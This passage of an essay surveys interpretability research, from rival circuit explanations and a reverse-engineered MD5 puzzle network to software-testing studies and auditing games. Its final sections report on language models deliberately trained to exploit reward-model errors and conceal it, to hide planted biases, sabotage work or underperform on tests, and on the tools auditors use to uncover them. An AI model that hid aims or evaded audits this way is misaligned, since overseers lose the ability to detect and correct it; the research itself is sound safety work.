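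Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with algorithms. One can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Only the first algorithm requires working out whether both inputs are on. There are 56 such algorithms, counting only formulas up to a certain depth. The researchers took two algorithms and searched the network for groups of units that might carry out their steps, using the same kind of swap as in the example with the carried 1. They found 159 assignments of steps to units that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

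The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. The counts that started from circuits are underestimates, because that search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm in one place. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

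To see whether the problem was confined to toy tasks, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different if one includes a connection that the other leaves out, even if that connection hardly matters. Running a subnetwork alone also shows only that it could do the job, not that the full network depends on it. Anyone can see exactly what arithmetic the network does, whereas Ashby's experimenter could not tell a spring from a capacitor behind a cover. But the evidence doesn't settle which simpler description of that arithmetic to call the mechanism. The two recipes for XOR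 do describe different mechanisms, and both passed the tests.

### Do large models have the same problem?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The proof relies on how quickly the number of candidate circuits grows with the number of connections. Forty connections have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each connection raises or lowers the output slightly, and the total can take only 20,000 noticeably different values, huge numbers of subsets must produce nearly the same total. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the model will then give the same answer with any of these subsets. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, but not that a search would find them or that the model uses them all.

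*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in three families of language models by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Disabling neurons by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than disabling them by substituting activations from another input.

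Circuits that look different may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, varying the inputs produced circuits with different connections but the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns a change of inputs and the other a change of method. But an auditor who reports a single circuit from a single analysis can't tell whether other inputs or methods would have produced an equivalent one.

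Other evidence suggests that a sufficiently narrow question can have a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose activations, when copied from one input to another, usually carry over the first input's answer. They studied GPT-2 and five models with the same design that differed from each other only in their random starting point. All six did the task with Mary and John almost perfectly. GPT-2 needed three heads, while in each of the other five exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough.

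The answer still depends on what "usually" means. With a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five models needed three heads, and one model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. A network can cross the threshold without noticeably changing its behaviour, so the size of a circuit depends partly on the threshold.

### What should count as the right explanation?

One response is to demand more of an explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions for a step-by-step account of a network, each of which may fail on only a small share of inputs:

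- The account, run from the beginning, matches what the network holds after every step.
- Each step of the account matches the network's own step when both start from what the network actually holds.
- One can replace the beginning of the network, up to any step, with the account and still get the same output.
- One can replace any single step of the network with the corresponding step of the account and still get the same output.

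Checking each step of an account separately is not enough, because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5 per cent of inputs, and each fails on different ones, the whole account is wrong half the time. Palumbo and colleagues used their conditions to test an account of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They conclude that the transformer first sorts the formula into clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false for the variables, of which there are only 32.

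These conditions would reject many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, mainly because the conditions apply to the whole network and not to a subnetwork run alone. More than one explanation may still meet them, though. Méloux and colleagues had already required every unit in a circuit to match its logic gate, and hundreds of interpretations per circuit still passed. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, since they question why one extra unit should be a reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

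Another response is to accept several explanations for different purposes. Physicists do this in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motions in terms of different quantities. Those formulations agree about every experiment, whereas two explanations of a neural network have agreed only on the tests that researchers ran. Some purposes also require more than one explanation. Any circuit that works is enough to predict an answer, but removing a dangerous ability requires knowing every circuit that could produce it.

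He and colleagues test separate claims about what an intervention will do, rather than searching for a complete explanation. "Swapping these three heads carries over the answer at least 90 per cent of the time" can be true whatever else is true of the network. Their theory gives the minimum number of trials needed, on average, to establish such a claim. Let D be the average information each trial provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. Keeping the risk of a false verdict below α then takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average. With α at 5 per cent and D at 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If the two mechanisms look the same in every permitted experiment, D is zero and no number of trials is enough.

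The number of trials needed rises steeply near the threshold. If the heads succeed 92 per cent of the time instead of 94, the gap above 90 per cent is half as large, and establishing the claim takes about four times as many trials. He and his colleagues registered 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and predicted how many trials each claim would need. They established 220 of them, and about nine in ten took as many trials as predicted.

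This is the most convincing of the three responses, since it replaces a vague question about the true mechanism with one that has an answer. But it leaves out much of what people want from an explanation. Knowing that three heads carry the answer doesn't explain how they compute it. The claims also concern only one kind of intervention, and the experiments that set neurons to zero suggest that another kind could give different results.

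The benchmark networks partly avoid this problem. Training by swapping keeps spare parts from serving as alternative routes for information, so it removes many of the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues would have found. The built-in answer is close to the only one because of this step, which ordinary training does not include.

### Are the builder's parts the right units?

Gupta and colleagues assigned roles to whole attention heads and MLPs. Training did not control how a head divided work among its components, so they scored methods only at the level of heads. Researchers who choose the units in advance also decide what form a correct answer can take, a choice nobody has made for an ordinary network.

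The obvious candidate for a smaller unit is the single neuron, one number in a layer's activations. Researchers have generally distrusted it because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has numbers. For instance, a network can store three concepts in two numbers by representing them as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can distinguish the concepts as long as only one is present at a time, but the first number is used to represent all three. Lindner and colleagues saw something similar when they compressed the counting network. The mark and the fraction mostly kept places of their own, the symbols that don't affect the count disappeared, and the numbers recording each symbol's position had to share places.

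Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They do this hoping that each feature will stand for one concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions. They assumed that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. They tried to find where the language model Gemma-2 stores that position, using swaps to check. The model responded as predicted in 54 per cent of swaps with sparse autoencoder features, averaged over its layers. The figure was 63 per cent with plain neurons and 76 per cent with directions trained specifically to pass this test, each of which can combine many neurons.

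The trained directions have an unfair advantage, because training can find a direction that passes the swaps even if the network doesn't normally use it. Researchers may also be looking for a concept that the network doesn't use. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in two-digit additions, swaps in even the best layer of Llama-3.1 had the predicted effect only 65 per cent of the time. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the model may not add the way schoolchildren do. Researchers would know which explanation was right if the network had a built-in adder.

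Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons for finding such concepts. This makes it more plausible that researchers can use neurons as units without translating them first. The method could select many neurons at once, so the result does not imply that each concept has its own neuron. A complete list of what each neuron does would also not explain how the neurons work together, just as knowing that every transistor in the 6502 is a simple switch did not explain how the chip runs a game.

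Gupta and colleagues suggest giving roles to units smaller than attention heads, which would allow a fairer test of methods that work with neurons or features. Researchers could then check whether a method finds the units they chose, but they would not learn which units ordinary training produces, because they would have forced the network to use theirs.

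## How do outside and inside study work together in practice?

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, supplying every weight but not saying what the network did. The firm's staff had designed it by hand, so they knew its mechanism, as with the compiled networks, but solvers had to work it out. The puzzle page gave one sample input, "vegetable dog", which produced the output 0, and Jane Street suggested starting with the last two layers.

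Nearly every other input also gives 0, so from outside the network behaves like a combination lock. The designers also prevented anyone from using gradients to find the input that produces a different output. They weren't certain that anyone would solve the puzzle. Jane Street's account follows Alex, a final-year university student who did.

### The last two layers

Alex began by looking inside the network. Every weight was a whole number, which training almost never produces, so somebody must have chosen them. The last layer had 48 weights in three groups of 16. The layer before it contained three copies of the same weights, and its biases, the fixed numbers that units add to their sums, differed by one from each copy to the next. Alex worked out that these two layers compare 16 computed bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) with 16 stored ones.

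Let v be a computed byte and x the stored byte it should match. ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. For each byte, the two layers calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, this is 0 − 2·0 + 1 = 1. If v is 3 more than x, it is 2 − 2·3 + 4 = 0. If v is less than x, all three terms are zero. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is 1 if every byte matches and zero or less otherwise.

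A second solver's write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), confirms by computer that the formula works for stored bytes from 1 to 254. The write-up gives the network's usual output as −15, whereas Jane Street gives 0. They probably differ because the write-up leaves out a ReLU after the last layer, which would turn −15 into 0.

Alex now knew which 16 bytes the rest of the network had to produce. He did not know how it produced them, or from what input, and about 2,700 layers remained.

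### A smaller network that was just as obscure

Alex spent hours looking for recognisable circuits in diagrams of the connections, without success. He then tried to have a computer find the input. ReLU is not linear, but linear conditions can describe it with an extra variable that records whether the sum is negative. This turns the whole network into a list of conditions on whole numbers, and a standard program can search for an input that satisfies them all. Alex started such a program, but it did not finish.

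He therefore simplified the network, mainly with three rules:

- A unit with a single incoming connection of weight 1 only copies a number, so one can merge it with the unit it copies. In about 1,500 layers, 80 per cent of the units did nothing else.
- If all of a unit's incoming weights are positive, its sum cannot be negative, so ReLU has no effect and the unit's inputs can go straight to the next layer.
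- If two units in a layer have exactly the same inputs, one of them is enough.

These reductions cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the search still did not finish. Alex then calculated the highest value each unit could reach, layer by layer, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that together meet a list of logical conditions. In a day the solver cut 200,000 variables to 20,000, then made no further progress.

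All of this was white-box study, and Alex apparently made no mistakes in it. He had a much shorter description of the network but still had no idea what the network was for. The simplifications also depended on the network having been built by hand from whole numbers. In a trained network, hardly any weight is exactly 1, so the first rule would almost never apply.

### Guessing what a puzzle-maker would build

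Alex got further by thinking about the designers, who presumably wanted a puzzle that people could solve but a search program could not. That suggested a function that is easy to calculate forwards and very hard to reverse. Hash functions are the standard example. They turn a text of any length into a number of fixed length, and with a good one, the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it.

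The layer widths followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated exactly 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks of computation, and concluded that nearly all of them did. This was not quite right, since the hash function MD5 works in 64 steps, but it gave him a short list of candidates to test.

He then fed strings into the network, calculated their hashes with ordinary programs, and compared the results with the values at the second-to-last layer. Of the common hash functions, only MD5 matched. The number of stored bytes had already suggested MD5, because its hashes are 16 bytes long, while those of SHA-1 and SHA-256 are 20 and 32.

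In this test, Alex treated about 2,700 layers as a black box and looked only at their inputs and outputs. But he had to open the network to find where the results came out, because its official output would have been 0 for every string he tried, whichever hash function was inside.

If the network had been computing something unrelated to MD5, all 16 bytes would match for a given string only about once in 3 × 10³⁸ cases. A few matches were therefore overwhelming evidence that it computed MD5 for those strings. Alex knew they didn't prove that it did so for every string.

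### A bug that nobody had planned

For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network's results did not match MD5. Alex thought this might be a deliberate weak point and spent two days tracing it. He had Gemini, Google's AI model, write an ordinary MD5 program, and he recorded each variable's values as it ran. He then searched the network's 32 blocks for the same values. Some groups of units matched a variable exactly, while others held intermediate results.

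Alex now knew which parts to look for, unlike Jonas and Kording's imagined neuroscientist, and he could label units that had meant nothing to him for days. He ran long inputs through both the program and the network and followed both calculations to the first point where they differed.

The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 scrambles a message together with its length in bits. In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, which defines the function, Rivest specifies that the length is stored low-order byte first. A message of 48 characters has 384 bits, which is too large a number for one byte, so the correct bytes are 128, 1, 0 and 0 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384). The network instead held 384, 0, 0 and 0.

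A later step split the first number into eight binary digits, each of which should be 0 or 1. When that number was 384, the step set seven of the digits to 1 and left the remaining 130 in the lowest place (130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384). The network accepts at most 55 characters, so Alex could check every possible length. He worked out how to alter MD5 to reproduce the network's mistakes.

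Alex had explained the bug correctly, but this brought him no closer to the answer. He wrote to the company and learned that the bug was an accident. Guessing the designers' purpose had helped him when it suggested a hash function, but he lost two days when it led him to take a mistake for a clue. He could check the first guess by comparing outputs, but no test of the network could have checked the second, because its weights would be the same whether or not somebody had put the bug there on purpose.

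Alex still had to find the right input, which the puzzle's author had made easy to guess. Hints in the description and the code pointed to two lower-case English words separated by a space, in the same form as "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words. He found the answer with a longer list. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, it is "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods using more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge.

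The same write-up concludes that nobody needs the middle layers, since the last two contain the target and a search of likely phrases took about a second. That is true for someone who already knows the target is an MD5 hash. The search also began with phrases from Sutton's essay, and the first one tried was correct, so the writer had probably learned the answer elsewhere. Alex's route was slower, but it better shows what someone without that knowledge faces.

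This is still one successful solver's story, and the company that set the puzzle chose to tell it. *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC*, a later Jane Street puzzle, gives solvers both inside and outside evidence from the start. They get the complete layout of a chip, with nothing labelled, and some sample inputs and outputs.

### What developers know about large systems

Professional developers also combine these kinds of evidence, often in systems too large for one person to know completely. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers for about an hour each. They then asked 56 professionals, including eight of the interviewees, to rate their agreement with 32 statements.

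The interviewees distinguished knowing what a component does from knowing how it does it. Levy and Feitelson call these black-box and white-box comprehension. The terms here describe what a person understands, regardless of how they learned it, so a developer can gain black-box comprehension from a manual without running the component.

Most interviewees thought that black-box comprehension was enough to use a component. One pointed out that most developers who use a face-recognition function have no idea how it works. Changing or repairing a component usually requires knowing how it works inside, except for some simple bugs. Developers avoid looking inside when they can. They may trust a package because it is popular, or alter some code and run the existing tests to see whether anything breaks.

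This fails when something inside a component affects the rest of the system. For instance, a function may change data that other functions use, or go wrong when two parts of the program call it at once. One manager described a system that tracked poorly because it adjusted badly to changing light. The developers had to improve the part that controlled exposure and did not need to change the tracking.

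Levy and Feitelson also describe "unboxable" comprehension, which means knowing the assumptions and reasons behind a design. Nobody can reconstruct these from the code. For example, a file system's code shows whether the program waits for each operation to finish, but not why its author made that choice. This is a kind of construction knowledge, and Alex lacked it when he found the bug. He got it as developers often do, by asking the people who built the system. If they have left, the knowledge may be gone. One interviewee described code in which people could still fix bugs although nobody understood its philosophy any more. Documentation helps but goes out of date, and one manager's attitude to comments in code was to "respect them and suspect them".

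Survey respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −3 to 3. Agreement averaged 1.86 that understanding code may require information from outside it, 1.75 that people can use a well-designed component with little understanding of its internals, and 1.45 that white-box comprehension is deeper. This is weak confirmation, because the researchers wrote the statements to reflect their own conclusions and recruited people through personal contacts. All the interviewees and 81 per cent of the survey respondents came from the same country. The researchers also recorded what experienced people believe about understanding, but did not test whether those who know a component's internals are better at predicting its behaviour or repairing it.

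### Running the program or reading it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, did test what people find from outside and from inside, in an experiment that a journal published in 1987. The participants were 32 professionals from NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 students at the University of Maryland. They looked for faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines, which contained 34 faults in all. Each person examined three programs and used a different technique on each:

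- In functional, or black-box, testing, people had the specification and could run the program. They chose inputs based on the specification and checked whether the outputs agreed with it.
- In structural, or white-box, testing, people had the source code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. Only then did they receive the specification and judge the outputs they had collected.
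- In code reading, people had the source code and the specification but could not run anything. They worked out what each small piece did, combined these into an account of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.

The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour compared with 1.8 for each kind of testing. The professionals still preferred functional testing, the technique they had mostly used before, because they believed it was the most effective. One group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing but worse with structural testing. A smaller group showed no clear difference between the techniques.

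The techniques also found different faults. These are the average percentages found across all participants:

| Kind of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (a wrong assumption about another part) | 47 | 31 | 25 |
| Control (the program takes a wrong path) | 43 | 67 | 49 |
| Omission (something is missing from the code) | 56 | 61 | 39 |
| All faults | 54 | 55 | 41 |

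Basili and Selby sorted the faults in two separate ways, so the omissions overlap with the other classes. One program was supposed to plot points with positive or negative coordinates, but its author had forgotten to handle negative values of y. A tester who starts from the specification will naturally try a negative value, but one who wants every statement to run has no reason to, because missing code has no statements to run. Structural testers found no omissions in 44 per cent of cases.

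Code readers had an advantage in finding interface faults. Another program kept lists of numbers. When a list had one element, the program gave its length as 0, reported that it was empty, returned 0 as its first element and refused to delete that element. These look like four separate failures to a tester, but the source code shows that they have a common cause. The program marks the end of each list with a number, which is 0 for a new list, but the four routines behave as if an empty list had the number 1. Basili and Selby point out that a reader who finds a fault has also located it, while a tester still has to search the code, so a fair comparison of effort should include that search.

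Outside testing also depends on somebody noticing the failure. On average, the two kinds of testing made 68 per cent of the faults visible in the output, but testers reported only 70 per cent of those. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Their estimates had no correlation with the true share in functional testing, but a correlation of 0.79 in code reading.

### Later experiments

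Later experiments have not confirmed that reading is best. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight runs of a similar comparison, with a total of 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. It found that functional and structural testing were equally effective and that both did better than reading. Only six of the runs included reading, and its success varied considerably from program to program.

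Part of the difference may come from the methods. Juristo and colleagues' structural testers had to try both outcomes of every decision in the program, which is more demanding than running every statement. The researchers also counted a tester as successful if one of the tests could reveal the fault, even if the tester missed it, whereas a reader had to report the fault. This measure favours testing, since Basili and Selby's testers overlooked 30 per cent of the failures they could have seen.

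Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo (2017), in *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques*, ran four more experiments measuring faults found per hour and combined the results with those of seven earlier ones. Their own experiments showed no significant difference in efficiency between black-box testing, white-box testing and reading, although the program being tested did affect it. In the combined results, black-box and white-box testing again performed alike, while the efficiency of reading seemed to depend on other factors. Of the 17 related experiments they list, only Basili and Selby's session at NASA and the contractor used professionals.

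The experiments therefore give no general reason to prefer outside or inside study, but the different strengths in the table are a reason to use both. If two people work separately and their misses are independent, a functional tester and a reader would together find about 81 per cent of control faults and 63 per cent of interface faults. Two functional testers would find more control faults (89 per cent) but fewer interface faults (52 per cent).

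This calculation is only a rough guide, since both people may well miss the same difficult faults. Basili and Selby also cite a thesis by W. C. Hetzel in which a mixture of functional testing, structural testing and reading was no more effective than functional testing alone. None of these studies let people use a result from one method to decide where to look with the other, as Alex did. He learned from comparing outputs that the network computed MD5 and where it stopped doing so, and then found out why by tracing the units.

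In all of these cases, people also needed to know what the system was supposed to do. Without the specification, Basili and Selby's structural testers could run every statement but could not tell which outputs were wrong. Alex recognised the stored length as a mistake because he had MD5 to compare it with. If the designers had wanted a slightly different hash function, the same seven layers would have been correct. The makers of a trained network have no such standard for its parts, so they may trace a bad output to particular units and still not know what those units should have done.

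## Is a planted behaviour in a trained model easier to find from outside or inside?

Researchers can supply part of the missing standard by training a network to behave in a particular way and recording what they did. In an auditing game, one team trains a language model this way, and a second team investigates the model and tries to describe the behaviour without knowing what it is. Researchers often call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism", after the flies and mice that stand in for other animals in biology.

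The builders know which behaviour they trained for and can test whether the model shows it. They don't know what mechanism the model learned, so they can use an auditing game to score an investigator's description of a behaviour, but not an explanation of how the network produces it. Training may also have unintended effects. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 before fine-tuning. An investigator who reported the short answers would lose the game even though the report was accurate.

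### A model with a hidden aim

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models. A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the reward model wrongly gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the language model may learn to add chocolate to recipes that don't call for it.

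*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic instilled the aim in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of training used text that included fabricated documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The other five served as a check, because if the model also acts on those, it must have learned them from the documents.

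The auditors had up to three days to find the aim behind the model's odd habits. Three of the four teams could talk to the model, examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it did not find the aim. Between them, the successful teams examined activations with sparse autoencoders, used unusual prompts to provoke revealing answers, and searched the training data.

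Four teams are too few to settle much. If access made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. The winning teams received the weights and the data together, so the result can't show which they needed.

### What the training data contributed

People cannot repeat the same audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and a search of the data by meaning were the key to finding the aim.

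Those two routes partly overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. People usually interpret an autoencoder's feature by reading the passages that activate it most. If those passages come from the Oxford documents, looking up the feature is an indirect way of searching the training data.

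Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested agents that had no access to the data, and gave some of them a new white-box tool, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two more copies of the audited model. One learns to turn activations into a short text, and the other learns to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards the first copy for texts that let the second rebuild the original activations accurately. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

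According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents using these autoencoders found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without any training data. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a text that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

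This is good evidence that the aim can be read from inside, although about six attempts in seven failed. The choice of layer also mattered, as texts from a version of the tool trained on a later layer described particular habits but not the aim behind them. The texts sometimes contain false details too, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

The task was easier for agents that could search only the first-stage text, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The new tool gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent most of their searches there.

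Access to the training data thus explains most of the success in this game. It is a third kind of access, distinct from talking to the model and from inspecting its weights. But the builders had put the answer into the data in plain English. Anthropic notes that in a real model the data responsible for a fault may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

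*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader basis for comparing methods than one model with one aim. It uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Half of the models were trained on conversations in which an assistant displays the habit, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests that revealed the habit.

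Sheshadri and colleagues found that, when asked, models trained on documents at first described their habits on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. They then trained the models to give answers that did not reveal the habits, and for half of the models they also penalised answers that did. With the penalty, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

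The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted habit. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up.

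Three of the outside tools use a model in ways that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow:

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a message.
- In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer.

By themselves these tools were no better than chat. They became the three best once a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for them:

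| Added to ordinary chat | Access | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | outside | 35.5 |
| Text completion with varied prompts | outside | 58.0 |
| User sampling with varied prompts | outside | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | outside | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | outside | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | inside | 22.3 |

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the answers in some direction. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The other inside tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), the logit lens (which shows what words already score highest at a middle layer) and a second kind of steering.

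How well the inside tools worked depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. For models trained on documents without the penalty for revealing answers, the five inside tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. For models trained with the penalty, the inside tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat. Models trained on conversations with the penalty were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent over all tools, and no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

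### Why the outside tools won

Text completion ranks first because of its results on the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6 per cent of investigations of these models without the penalty and 82.6 per cent with it. Since the four groups are equal in size, its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents tends to produce similar documents when asked to continue raw text.

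User sampling also worked in a similar way on the models that praise only people from Anthropic. When asked to write a user's message, these models wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated those users with how it treated others. Agents using this tool found the habit in 15 of 16 attempts in one group of models and 14 of 16 in another, while none of the inside tools helped. In both examples the investigator recovered part of the training data from the model's outputs, so the success of outside study in AuditBench is partly further evidence that training data helps.

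The comparison also depends on the agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, a direct clue that the model wrote code only to pass the tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have used both kinds of tool better. AuditBench therefore shows which tools helped this agent, but is weaker evidence of how much information the models' internals contained.

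### Models that explain themselves and models that don't

Even a good questioner can only work with what a model's outputs reveal. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied what the outputs reveal. They trained 720 models to make decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently explain a rule they did not use. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and had to predict further decisions.

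When the explanations were true, questioning the model worked at least as well as every inside tool. When they were missing or false, which is where one would expect inside access to help, gradient-based methods improved the predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a similar pattern with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They trained models to choose the biased answer, but not in how to justify it. The models' written reasoning still sometimes mentioned the bias. Across 163 models, how often it did so had a correlation of 0.79 with how well an agent found the bias from outside. All three inside tools helped the agent find the racial bias, whereas steering made it worse at finding one about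 age.

Some newer methods use access to a model's weights to make it more likely to reveal planted behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of additional weights on about 600 models with known planted behaviours. When they attach these weights to a different model and ask about its behaviour, the model often describes a habit it would otherwise not mention. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 for the next-best method and 44 for the best earlier inside tool. The lead over outside methods may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues' paper now reports 58.0 per cent for text completion.

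Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on a copy of the 2025 model with the hidden aim. The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 without it, but never revealed the aim behind them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the success of such adapters ranged from almost perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model was trained. It proposes training a separate adapter for each audited model, using that model's training data. *WaXup* (2026) reports a further improvement on smaller AuditBench models in every category it tested.

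### Is outside access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits, but at that time nobody had compared black-box and white-box methods on dozens of models with known faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued more modestly that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests require no knowledge of a system's internals and carry fewer risks than fuller access. AuditBench partly supports this second view, in that the best tools needed only inputs and outputs.

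But an auditor with an ordinary chat window does not have those tools. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts letting a model finish a user's message as black-box access, but acknowledges that this goes beyond the standard service. An auditor without these tools is closer to the agent that could only chat, which failed in almost two thirds of its investigations. The best set-up failed in 42 per cent even with these tools.

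Outside study works better when the fault is easy to see. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to disguise it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automatic tester used about 700 instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who read the reports and a selection of transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The tester's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but they were easy to miss among thousands of others.

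Casper and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, but the games give less support to the idea that access to weights and activations would be enough by itself. Shenoy and colleagues recount an earlier game in which none of ten methods, some of which used the models' internals, reliably identified the models that deliberately did badly on tests. The additional access with the best record so far is access to the training data, which Casper and colleagues had listed separately as "outside-the-box".

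### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

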